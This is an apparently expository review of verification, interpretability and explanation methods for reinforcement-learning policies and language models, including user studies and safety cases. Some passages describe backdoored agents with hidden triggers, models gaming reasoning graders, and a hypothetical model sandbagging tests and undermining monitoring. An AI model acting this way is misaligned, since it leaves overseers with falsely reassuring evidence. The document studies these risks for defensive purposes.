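- Patching robustness means that the circuit still matches the network on chosen images when the rest of the network takes any values that inputs in a given region could produce. The match then doesn't depend on one convenient choice of fixed values.

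To check either property, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, and the verifier bounds the difference between the two outputs. They find the circuit with the kind of greedy search that Bassan and colleagues used for abductive explanations, but remove parts of the network instead of input features.

The tests covered four image tasks. For handwritten digits, the parts were single neurons; for the other tasks, they were filters, groups of neurons that look for the same pattern across an image. These are the results for input robustness:

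| Task | Average parts, sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that were robust | Average parts, proved circuit | Average time for proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The sampling method took less than a second on average, but most of its circuits stopped matching the network somewhere in the region. The proved circuits always matched and were only slightly larger. For patching robustness, 33 to 63 per cent of the circuits found with the usual fixed values passed, depending on the task and the values. Finding proved circuits took between 176 and 5,409 seconds on average.

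A greedy search may keep parts that the circuit doesn't need. Suppose one part adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3. Removing either one changes the output, but removing both does not, so a search that tests one part at a time keeps both. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the circuit must have both kinds of robustness, the patching region contains the input region, and the activations meet a technical condition. Under these conditions, a circuit that matches the network still matches it after more parts are added.

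Even so, a different circuit might be smaller. To look for the smallest, Hadad and colleagues find blocking sets, groups of parts whose removal makes any circuit fail. They then compute the smallest hitting set, which contains at least one part from each blocking set. In the experiments, they considered only blocking sets with up to three parts. The size of the hitting set is always a lower limit on the size of the smallest circuit, and in some runs the hitting set was itself a proved circuit.

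A circuit is a surrogate made from part of the network itself, and these proofs check that it agrees with the full network, a check that surrogate trees usually lack. If the circuit scores braking 2 points above accelerating, and the gap between the network's two scores is always within 0.5 of the circuit's gap, the network also scores braking higher. But the agreement holds only in small regions around particular images. The verifier also has to analyse the full network alongside the circuit, so the circuit doesn't make the proof easier. And a list of 19 filters shows where the computation happens but doesn't describe the algorithm.

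### Plans and goals inside game-playing agents

Research on the internals of reinforcement-learning policies has relied mainly on experiments. Changing a network's internal activity and watching what the agent does gives stronger evidence than a co-activation graph, because it can show that the activity affects behaviour.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent has no built-in planning procedure.

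The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's activity how the agent would later move itself and the boxes across each square. The probes could identify planned routes before the agent took them. When the researchers changed the activity to represent a different route, the agent's behaviour changed too, so the plans were influencing its actions and were not merely detectable by the probes. The network built its plans in a way that resembled a search forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

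Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a similar Sokoban network. They found channels (groups of units that cover the whole board) representing movement in particular directions, and weights that extend a path from one square to the next.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini et al., 2023) deals more directly with goal misgeneralisation. It studies a network that had learned to guide a mouse to cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels in the network that track the cheese, and they could partly control where the mouse went by changing the activity in these channels.

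So far, these accounts rest only on experiments, and the compact proofs and certified circuits above do not cover them. The researchers tested their interventions on a limited set of levels. A proof would also have to bound the effect of everything the account leaves out. In the maze network this effect may be large, since the eleven channels gave only partial control. The Sokoban networks also carry information from one step to the next, and policies with memory are especially hard to verify.

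Engineers could start by trying to prove a smaller claim, such as that a Sokoban agent pushes left whenever its internal plan marks a left push from its current square. This is a step-wise property whose inputs are internal activations instead of observations. A proof would show that the agent follows its plan, but not that the plan solves the level.

### Readable features in language models

Most neurons in a large language model respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Researchers therefore often train a second network whose units, called features, are easier to describe, and interpret those instead. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, test how well two kinds match the original model:

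- A sparse autoencoder takes the model's internal state at one layer, represents it with a few active features from a large set, and tries to reconstruct the state from them.
- A transcoder has the same form, but tries to reproduce the output of one of the model's own components, a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has an internal state of 768 numbers for each word or part of a word, and the autoencoder has 24,576 features. The autoencoder computes W₂φ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the internal state, the W's and b's are learned weights, and φ leaves most features at zero. Another language model usually labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it.

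Ladner and Althoff first tested whether the most active features stay the same when the wording changes. For each sentence, they recorded the internal states produced by different paraphrases and drew a box around them. They then searched this box for the point that changed the top 20 features most. These are approximate averages over all layers, converted from the paper's overlap scores:

| Model and method | Top 20 features that remained, one synonym changed | Top 20 features that remained, sentence rewritten |
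|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 18 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 18 | 14 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 16 | 12 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 13 | 7 |

In one example, the sentence is a question about how someone could "culture" a sample with laboratory equipment, and the paraphrases change words such as "someone" to "somebody". At the worst point in the box, all four biological features dropped out of the top eight. A safety monitor that relied on these features could miss the request.

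However, the worst point may not correspond to any real sentence. A box around a few paraphrases also contains combinations of values that none of them produced, much like the impossible inputs in the time-to-collision example. The paper attributes these results to paraphrases, but ordinary paraphrases may change the features less.

### Certifying the match layer by layer

A match is defined as δ-equivalence. An autoencoder is δ-equivalent to the model at a layer if, for every internal state in the box, every number in its reconstruction is within δ of the original. For example, if the state is (2.0, −1.0) and the reconstruction is (1.8, −0.7), the largest difference is 0.3. A transcoder's output is compared with the output of the MLP instead.

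To find δ, Ladner and Althoff build a network that computes the difference between the original and the reconstruction, and use the verifier CORA to bound its output. They adjust δ until they find roughly the smallest value that CORA can prove. They also search for actual points with a large difference, so the true value lies between the largest difference they find and the bound CORA proves. The median time was about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

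Both results grew in GPT-2's later layers, which means the autoencoders and transcoders are less accurate there and the growth is not due only to loose bounds. The method also worked on a 131,072-feature autoencoder for Llama 3.2 1B, although the bounds were looser.

Training the GPT-2 autoencoder for layer 6 on whole sets of states cut its certified error by about 90 per cent and its average number of active features from 74 to 14. But the certified error was still about 50 for the median sentence and above 870 for a quarter of the sentences. The median box extended only 0.69 from its centre, so the remaining error could be far larger than the changes caused by the paraphrases.

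The improvement also depends on the size of the box. Retraining reduced the median certified error by 70 per cent at a fixed radius of 0.1 and by 40 per cent at 0.05, but almost tripled it at 0.01. The retrained autoencoder therefore handled large changes better but did worse close to the original sentence.

Even after retraining, CORA could guarantee for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would stay in the top 20. Ladner and Althoff suggest that the model itself is partly responsible, because changing one word to a synonym altered GPT-2's prediction of the next word in 21 per cent of cases. A faithful autoencoder should show different features when the model does something different.

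The guarantee may also understate how many features stay in the top 20. It counts a feature only if that feature would stay there with all competing features at their highest values at once, a combination that may be impossible. And since only 14 features were active on average, at least six of the top 20 were typically inactive to begin with.

### From one layer to a whole model

These results cover one layer at a time. To verify the whole model, a prover would have to show that every state leaving one layer's box falls inside the next layer's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes were about five times too small for this. Ladner and Althoff propose enlarging them, using tighter bounds, or retraining parts of the model.

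*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to connect the layers through a compact proof. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to reconstruct many layers. In principle, a program could turn any crosscoder into a proof, so nobody would have to write a new proof for each task.

Each layer multiplies the previous layer's error bound by the largest factor by which it can magnify a difference in its input, then adds a new error. If each layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.01, the bound is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and more than 10 after ten. In tests on a small model that writes children's stories, the method gave useful bounds within a single MLP layer but none for the full model.

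Much of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron. The paper reduces this error by training the crosscoder so that one feature dominates at each neuron. In the middle layer, keeping only the dominant feature preserved 63 per cent of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary crosscoder. A proof could therefore ignore more interactions between features, but stronger training of this kind also made the full reconstruction less accurate.

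None of this work tests a language model as a reinforcement-learning policy that acts over many steps. The closest case is R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, which learned from the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning. Its autoencoder was about ten times less faithful than the one for Llama 3.2 1B, but the models and autoencoders differ in many ways, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning was the cause. Because the method doesn't depend on how a model was trained, researchers could apply it before and after reinforcement learning to see whether an autoencoder becomes less reliable.

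Most of the policies discussed earlier are not transformers, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the transfer of mechanistic methods beyond transformers as an open problem. It also warns that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence. Ladner and Althoff point out that even a perfectly δ-equivalent autoencoder could create false confidence, because it may have no separate feature for an unsafe concept that the model uses.

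## Do people understand a policy better with these tools?

In experiments, people can often predict what an agent will do or recognise its goal when given some kinds of explanation, but with other kinds they do no better than guessing. They are also poor at judging whether a formal specification rules out bad behaviour, even when it is presented in plain English. None of the studies described here gave people both a verification result and an explanation of the same policy, so they can't show whether the combination helps.

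A study may measure any of these things:

- whether people like an explanation or feel that they understand it
- whether they can predict what the policy will do
- whether they notice a fault
- whether they can judge if a specification rules out a behaviour

Users' approval of an explanation is not evidence that the policy is safe. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ratings of confidence or understanding measure only users' opinions, not whether an explanation works. The other measures test skills that people need to decide whether to deploy a policy.

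### Reading a specification

A sound proof can still be about the wrong property, so a person has to read the specification and decide whether it permits anything unacceptable. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people do this with signal temporal logic (STL), a language for stating what must happen within given time limits.

The 62 participants saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a specification of the plans the blue team could follow. Blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. In each of 30 cases, participants chose between three answers: blue always wins, blue can lose, or no plan satisfies the specification. Each specification appeared as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree.

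On average, they were right 45 per cent of the time. For half of the specifications, the correct answer was that Blue always won, so a person who gave that answer every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

The format made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English text, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole problem. People who knew more about formal methods did somewhat better (a correlation of 0.28), but the 13 most familiar with them were very confident in both their right and wrong answers. Participants as a whole were barely less confident when they were wrong.

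Participants usually recognised the specifications under which blue always wins, but they usually missed the ones that allowed blue to lose. A short formula shows how this can happen:

F[0,30] goal ∧ G[0,20] clear

F means "at some step in this period" and G means "at every step in this period". The formula requires a robot to reach the goal by step 30 and to stay clear of red players up to step 20. Suppose the robot wins if it reaches the goal within 30 steps and never comes near a red player. The formula doesn't guarantee a win, because it permits the robot to wait until step 21, walk past a red player and reach the goal at step 28. A reader who imagines only a safe route that takes 15 steps might miss this and conclude that the specification works.

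A single bad run makes the specification unsafe, so it cannot be shown to be safe by finding good runs, however many there are. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for a single winning plan instead of considering all of them.

They also searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable. They found 25, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

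### Practice and feedback

In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) examined whether people do better when they have to work through examples. The 55 participants each judged ten specifications for a robot that had to reach a goal within 30 steps without going next to a red player. For each specification, they answered either that the robot always wins or that it can lose.

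Some participants had to draw three winning runs before giving the first answer, or one losing run before giving the second. For some of these participants, a program also checked each run and rejected any that broke the specification.

| Group | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Specification only | 62% | 20 min |
| Drawing runs | 66% | 36 min |
| Drawing runs, with feedback | 67% | 40 min |

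All three groups scored above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but the differences between them were not significant. Each group had about 15 people, and scores typically varied by 15 points, so the study could easily have missed a benefit of ten points. Even the best group was wrong about one specification in three, which is far too often for a safety check. Participants' confidence again did not predict whether their answers were right.

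Without feedback, 34 per cent of the runs that people drew broke the specification. When the robot could lose, correct answers were more likely than wrong ones to be accompanied by such a run. Some people therefore seem to have reached the right answer by drawing a loss that the specification did not allow.

The feedback was a kind of verification result, but it covered only the run the person had drawn. Hurley and colleagues suggest that a program could instead show people edge cases, such as runs that barely satisfy the specification.

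### Asking about one run

People seem to do better when they have to consider only one run. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a program that uses video clips to answer questions about an agent. The user picks conditions from menus, for example that a car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The program turns these into a temporal-logic formula and searches recorded runs for clips that satisfy it.

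After about ten minutes of training, forty laypeople answered six questions in which they matched queries to clips or descriptions. On four of the questions, about 90 per cent of answers were correct, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring conditions on the middle of a clip.

Siu and colleagues also reanalysed data from an earlier study in which people judged whether a single run satisfied a formula. Accuracy was higher than in their own experiment, but the earlier participants had experience with temporal logic and chose between only two answers.

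Amitai and colleagues then tested whether queries help people find faults. They gave 13 graduate students driving agents that changed their behaviour after a hidden trigger. One agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and then tried to hit other cars. Eight students could make queries, while five watched a fixed video summary. They report that the students with queries did better, but the groups were too small to estimate by how much.

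The agent may still be able to cause a collision even if a search finds no clip of one, because the search covers only recorded runs. A model checker could answer the same query for every run in a model, so menus like these might also help people ask for proofs.

### Recognising a goal

Explanations would be especially valuable if they could reveal goal misgeneralisation, as in CoinRun. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can tell from an explanation which goal an agent is pursuing. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and the ghosts these make vulnerable, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly.

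Each of 100 participants used four kinds of explanation and answered four questions with each. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers | How well people felt it helped them understand the goal (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
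| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The ratings would have been a poor way to choose between these explanations. People rated the videos and the descriptions almost equally, although they were right nearly twice as often with the videos. They rated the reward forecasts lowest but had their second-highest accuracy with them.

Even the result for forecasts depends mostly on one goal. Only the agent that tried to lose a life received negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus signs. For the other three goals, they did little better than guessing. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the image a network relies on for a given goal may differ from the parts people think matter.

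No participants did the task without an explanation. The videos are recordings of behaviour, so people might do just as well by watching the agent play. Videos from training also might not reveal the fault in CoinRun, because they would show the agent reaching the coin in level after level.

### Judging whether an agent is safe

Shefin, Le and colleagues (2024) asked more directly about safety in *xSRL*. Their 270 participants, in nine groups of 30, studied an agent that had to reach a goal without collisions while under attack. Some saw estimates of risk and reward for particular states, some saw a graph made with CAPS, which groups similar states into readable clusters, and some saw a combination of the two. Participants had to predict the agent's action, explain it and say whether the agent would succeed.

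| Explanation | Correct answers, agent without a safety mechanism | Correct answers, agent with one |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Both | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combination works best, but it did no better than the graph alone for the agents without a safety mechanism, where a warning matters most. Its advantage for the other agents is uncertain because the paper's figures disagree. The graph's scores for three safety mechanisms are 80, 40.2 and 73.3 per cent, which average 64.5 per cent, but the paper gives 73.7.

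Participants also had to pick the safer of two agents. Between 40 and 93 per cent chose correctly, depending on the explanation and the safety mechanism. The lowest figure, for estimates alone, is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but in a group of 30 the difference could be due to chance.

All participants had also watched videos in which the agent failed under attack without a safety mechanism and succeeded with one. No group saw only the videos, so the explanations may have contributed little to these results.

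The combined explanation was also often unfaithful. The action in its graph matched the agent's real action between 32 and 63 per cent of the time, depending on the agent.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a more positive result for policies that control several agents. Each participant used two kinds of explanation, and the new kind led to better predictions and higher ratings. This comparison does not show whether either kind works better than no explanation.

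### Misplaced trust

An explanation can do harm if it makes people more confident without making them more accurate. In the Ms. Pacman study, people were "confident" or "very confident" in 47 per cent of their answers based on saliency maps, but only 24 per cent of those answers were right. With descriptions of the next action, 21 per cent of the "very confident" answers were right. The videos were the main exception, with accuracy rising from 31 per cent for "unconfident" answers to 60 per cent for "very confident" ones.

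These figures do not establish that the explanations caused the overconfidence, because there was no comparison group that saw no explanations. People might have been just as confident after only seeing a screenshot. Hurley and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a 2023 review of explainable AI in general, which found very poor performance even when people reported greater understanding and trust.

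*Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people with high trust in an AI assistant relied on it too much, and those with low trust relied on it too little. The correlation between trust and over-reliance ranged from 0.50 to 0.78. The assistants were not reinforcement-learning policies, but the result suggests that an explanation that raised trust in both good and bad policies could lead people to approve more bad ones.

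### Can size stand in for understanding?

User studies take time and money. Towers and colleagues cite a survey in which only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included a user study. Researchers often measure the size of a tree or program instead, or the time needed to verify it.

*XRL-Bench* (2024) avoids human ratings for another reason, that people tend to favour simple explanations and may reward persuasiveness. It measures fidelity and stability instead. This is a good objection to asking people whether they like an explanation, but a weaker one to tests with right and wrong answers, because a persuasive but false explanation should lead to wrong answers.

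The number of nodes is ambiguous even as a measure of effort. A balanced decision tree with 1,023 nodes needs nine tests to reach a decision, but a tree with 19 nodes can also need nine if its tests form a single chain. Working out one decision may take equally long with either tree, but reading the whole policy would take far longer with the larger one. Kohler and colleagues criticise node counts for this reason. Their distillation benchmark measures both kinds of effort without human participants.

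The two STL studies provide some direct evidence. Neither found that longer or more deeply nested specifications led to significantly more errors, although the specifications ranged from 17 to 49 symbols in one study and from 43 to 97 in the other. Decision trees were no easier to judge than formulas. Siu and colleagues saw a slight trend towards more errors on complex specifications, and other factors may have hidden a real effect. Both studies also tested specifications rather than policies. Still, the results do not support the assumption that people judge shorter descriptions more accurately.

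Verification time is an even weaker substitute. The two navigation controllers in the ARCH-COMP tests took very different times to verify, even though they were the same size and neither would be easier for a person to read.

To justify a substitute measure, researchers would have to show that it predicts how accurately people perform the task in question, and test this with policies and people not used to choose the measure. A measure that predicts how well people work out single decisions might not predict how well they find faults. Until someone runs such a test for shields, the node counts Rieder and colleagues report for their three-level explanations are evidence only that the trees are small.

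### How to test the combination

An experiment could ask engineers to review a set of policies, some safe and some faulty, and decide whether to approve each one for a stated use. Everyone would see the same recordings of the policy in action. The researchers would then assign people at random to four groups, which would receive:

- nothing more
- a verification result
- an explanation
- both a verification result and an explanation

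Some of the faults should lie outside what the proof covers. One policy could be the CoinRun agent, with a proof that it reaches the coin in at least 90 per cent of the training levels. Some of the explanations should be misleading, to test whether a correct proof makes people trust the explanations too much.

The main results would be the share of faulty policies that each group approves and the share of safe ones that it rejects. Combining the tools would be worthwhile if people with both approved fewer faulty policies than people with either alone, without rejecting many more safe ones.

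Two studies have already used parts of this design. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 37 people to receive explanations and 33 to receive none, and tested whether they could identify why an agent failed. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), 29 people predicted an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation, and judged whether the explanation contained false statements.

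The new experiment would need to be much larger. If scores varied as much as in Hurley and colleagues' study, it would need about 140 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference between them.

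## Does the combination add reliable assurance?

An explanation strengthens the case for a verified policy if it exposes faults that the proof misses. Even an accurate explanation may miss the same faults, because it may depend on the same environment model, inputs or people as the proof. None of the studies described so far measured how often explanations reveal faults in verified policies, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

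### Claims, evidence and assumptions

Engineers must combine many kinds of evidence to show that an aircraft or a nuclear plant is safe. They do this in an assurance case, called a safety case when the claim is about safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that uses evidence to make a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended setting. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) adds that the argument holds only while its stated context and assumptions hold.

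Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the smaller claims that together support it below. Each branch ends in evidence, such as a test result or a proof, and notes beside the claims state the assumptions.

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, use the example of a wheeled vehicle that delivers goods. It has to reach its destination before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones. One branch of its safety case might look like this:

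- **Claim:** the probability of a collision on any one mission is at most 0.1.
- **Evidence:** a model checker computes a probability of 0.06.
- **Assumptions:** the model reproduces how the vehicle moves and what its sensors detect, its definition of a collision covers every kind of contact that matters, and the vehicle runs the same network that the model checker analysed.

The figure of 0.06 does not support any of these assumptions, so each needs its own evidence. Someone also has to argue that the limit is acceptable. A vehicle that collides on one mission in ten has an 88 per cent chance of at least one collision in 20 missions.

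The wording of a requirement needs the same scrutiny. In the example, a hazard analysis found that the goods are at substantial risk if the vehicle spends a total of about 20 time steps or more in unsafe zones during the mission. But the resulting requirement is only that the vehicle will not be in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 time steps. An engineer could read this as a limit on each visit. A vehicle that makes three visits of 15 steps would then satisfy the requirement, although it spends 45 steps in unsafe zones.

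The collision requirement, which rules out a collision "on any mission with probability of 0.1", is also ambiguous. It presumably means the probability of a collision must not exceed 0.1, but someone could also read it as requiring only a 0.1 probability of avoiding one. Imrie and colleagues judge that their requirements need no further translation for the engineers. A model checker could verify a policy against either reading, but only a person who knows the hazard could say which proof belongs in the safety case.

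### What assurance guidance asks for

AMLAS, the University of York's guidance for machine learning, turns this kind of argument into a procedure. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) is the first version, and Paterson and colleagues' newer journal article also describes the method. Its six stages cover the scope of the case, the safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, engineers collect evidence and use it to fill in a template for part of the argument. If a stage fails, they may have to return to an earlier one.

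Paterson and colleagues treat formal proof as a useful supplement to testing, because tests are unlikely to cover every situation and, for some systems, a proof can cover some of what they miss. However, engineers may struggle to express a safety requirement as a formal property, and many industrial networks are too large for current verifiers. The most common kind of proof shows that small changes to an input do not alter the output, a property that may have little to do with safety.

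The guidance also requires engineers to go beyond the proof and argue that the verification represents the trained model and its operating environment well. This requirement directly addresses the model gap. Marzari and colleagues similarly point out that most verification methods for reinforcement learning analyse simplified versions of a policy and its environment, so people have to know what the simplification leaves out before they can interpret the guarantee.

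In their discussion of training, Paterson and colleagues accept that developers may choose a design because it is easier to interpret, reuse or run, but ask them to show that such choices do not compromise the safety requirements. They treat interpretability there as a practical aim that may compete with safety, rather than as evidence for it.

AMLAS mainly concerns supervised learning, in which the training data include a right answer for each input. Engineers can inspect such data before training and, for example, remove German signs from the data for a detector of British road signs. A reinforcement-learning policy instead generates its own data by acting, often in a simulator.

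Imrie and colleagues therefore adapt the data requirements in AMLAS-RL so that they apply to the simulator. The simulator has to reproduce the real dynamics, cover the operating environment and give the policy the kind of sensor readings the real system will provide. Separate plans for training, internal tests and verification replace the fixed datasets, and an independent team writes the verification plan. The requirements have to concern whole sequences of actions because it is hard to judge whether a single action is safe. Imrie and colleagues also name the opacity of policies as an obstacle to using them where safety matters.

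Gross contrasts the sepsis study with work by Jia and colleagues, who use hazard analysis and safety cases to find and reduce a policy's unsafe behaviour before deployment. The two approaches are complementary, because a hazard analysis can identify which unsafe behaviours to check for and a model checker can compute how often they happen.

Developers of the most capable language models have also started to use safety cases, although *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan) calls the debate about such cases nascent. In its September 2026 guidelines for safer reinforcement learning, OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power (quoted in thezvi, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

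The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists alignment training, containment and monitoring as three pillars of OpenAI's guidelines. Monitoring relies partly on a kind of explanation, since the models write out their reasoning step by step and monitors check it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI recommends hiding this reasoning from the automated graders that score a model during training. Otherwise, the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well while it continues to misbehave.

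Such reasoning is useful to a monitor only if it reveals what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes tests of "monitorability", or how dependably monitors can spot errors and unsafe conduct in what a model writes and does. Testing monitorability is better than assuming that the explanation is faithful, but the results apply only to the kinds of misbehaviour tested. According to the post, OpenAI has also introduced safety cases as a process.

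### Explanations as direct evidence

An explanation could support a safety claim directly. The best argument is that a safety case usually has to cover conditions that no proof covers, and knowing how a policy chooses its actions can help engineers predict what it will do there. If they know that a CoinRun agent follows the coin, they have some reason to expect it to reach a coin in a new place, a reason that a proof about the training levels doesn't give them.

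The safety case now also assumes, however, that the explanation is faithful. To support that assumption, engineers would need an experiment, such as moving the coin and watching where the agent goes. They could put the result directly in the safety case. The explanation would then add only the least-supported claim, that the agent will behave the same way in levels nobody has tried.

Abductive explanations from a verifier are proofs, so they don't have this weakness, but they apply only to the inputs that the verifier considered. Explanations with guarantees therefore have the same scope as other proofs, and explanations that apply to more inputs usually have no guarantee.

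A readable policy is a partial exception when engineers deploy it instead of a network, because readers can then inspect the policy itself. They can see that the three-leaf cart-pole tree never tests the cart's position, which is direct evidence that the policy cannot respond as the cart approaches the end of the track. Ruling out such a fault by reading a tree with hundreds of nodes is much harder.

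### Explanations as a check on a proof's assumptions

An explanation may help a safety team with limited time decide which of a proof's assumptions to check most carefully. A model checker's single figure for the probability of success doesn't help with this. The delivery vehicle, for example, has 48 range readings, 16 each for the goal, the unsafe zones and the obstacle. If an explanation showed that its decisions near the obstacle depend almost entirely on three of these readings, the team could test those three sensors carefully in rain, dust and bright sunlight. Similarly, Gross's evidence that the sepsis policy is sensitive to past doses suggests examining the data on past doses first.

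An explanation computed in a model cannot show that the model is wrong. If the simulated sensors work in rain and the real ones do not, the explanation will correctly show that the policy relies on the simulated sensors, and the model checker will correctly compute a low probability of collision in the model. Finding the error requires testing the real sensors in rain.

A ranking of input importance can also miss a dangerous assumption. The vehicle's policy does not observe how well the wheels grip the floor, so no ranking of its inputs can include grip, even though the collision probability may depend heavily on it. Feature importance can help a team decide which sensors to check, but it is a poor guide to what else in the model needs checking.

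### Explanations as a source of new properties

Whether an explanation is correct matters less if its only purpose is to suggest what to verify next. Suppose an explanation suggests that the delivery vehicle takes less account of unsafe zones when its energy is low. An engineer could use the model checker to compute the probability that the vehicle uses up its 20 steps in unsafe zones after its energy has fallen from the initial 250 to below 50. If the suggestion is right, the safety case gains a computed probability that doesn't depend on the explanation.

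This use also fits the existing guidance from Paterson and colleagues, who want verification data to be realistic but challenging and to over-represent cases likely to cause problems. Explanations are one way to find such cases. The bridge study's experiment with false dates showed how productive a well-chosen test can be.

This approach gives a team no way to know when it has verified enough properties. A team that has verified ten extra properties does not know whether an eleventh would have failed, and a reassuring explanation gives it no reason to look. thezvi has a related worry about OpenAI's guidelines, which ask developers to account for the remaining risks, and criticises the reliance on listing them. The new properties can also contain mistakes, since people are poor at judging what a specification permits.

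Even when an explanation leads to a real fault, ordinary testing might have found it in the same number of hours. The case for using explanations to find properties to verify therefore depends on how much effort they take compared with testing.

### Why two checks can miss the same fault

A proof and an explanation may look like separate evidence even when both rest on the same assumption. In the bridge study *COOL-MC*, Gross treats inspectors' ratings as the true condition of each bridge. The paper cites evidence that trained inspectors can differ by several points on the same component, and that internal corrosion is hard to detect in routine inspections. Gross leaves these errors out of the model because the data needed to represent them are rarely available.

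Suppose inspectors rate a bridge at 6 when its true condition is 3. The model checker computes the risk for a bridge at 6, and the explanation shows how the policy responds to a 6. Both are correct about the model, but neither reveals that the bridge needs urgent repairs. The experiment in which the policy received bridge 1's condition as only one of three levels does not address this problem, because a coarse rating can still be correct.

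Engineers could include rating errors without retraining the policy. Let P(o|s) be the probability that inspectors report o when the true state is s. If errors in different years are independent, the induced Markov chain has the transition probabilities

Tr(s, s′) = Σₒ P(o|s) · Tr(s, π(o), s′),

where π(o) is the action that the policy takes after seeing the report o. The bridges deteriorate according to their true condition, while the policy responds to what the inspectors report. The error rates would be guesses at first, but trying several would show how bad the inspections have to be before the safety claim fails.

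In the sepsis study, the same 47 features describe the model's states and are the only things the importance methods can rank. If survival depends on an allergy that nobody recorded, patients with and without it can end up in the same state. The model then gives both groups an average chance of survival, and no ranking can reveal that the allergy matters.

Gross mentions an older way to evaluate sepsis policies, which estimates a policy's value from the recorded outcomes of real patients, giving more weight to those whose treatment resembles what the policy would have chosen. The estimate can be imprecise and has no formal guarantee, but it doesn't use the model's transition probabilities, so it could expose some errors in them. It would still miss the allergy because it uses the same hospital database.

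People can also carry a mistake from one check to the other. An engineer who wrongly thinks the delivery vehicle's 20-step limit applies to each visit will verify that property and then look for explanations of unusually long visits. AMLAS-RL's independent verification team might notice the mistake, but two teams that use the same simulator can still miss the same fault in it.

With a capable language model, the shared weakness may be the model itself. Anthropic describes a hypothetical case in which developers cannot rule out that a model could deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities and undermine monitoring. If the model did both, it would make the test results and the monitoring reports falsely reassuring. OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that it depends less on any one of them, but the number of layers matters less than whether a single failure can defeat several at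 once.

### How much a second check can add

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 policies are faulty. Verification rejects 80 of the faulty policies but passes the other 20, along with all 900 sound ones. A policy that passes therefore has a 20 in 920, or 2.2 per cent, chance of being faulty.

Reviewers then use explanations to examine the 920 policies. If they catch half of the faulty ones and reject no sound ones, 10 of the remaining 910 policies, or 1.1 per cent, are faulty. If the explanations don't reveal the faults that verification missed, the chance of a fault stays at 2.2 per cent.

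The review's overall success rate does not tell us which of these results to expect. Suppose it can find 50 of the original 100 faulty policies. These are three of the possibilities:

| Faulty policies that both methods find | Faulty policies that only the review finds | Chance of a fault after passing both |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 2.2% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.1% |
| 30 | 20 | 0% |

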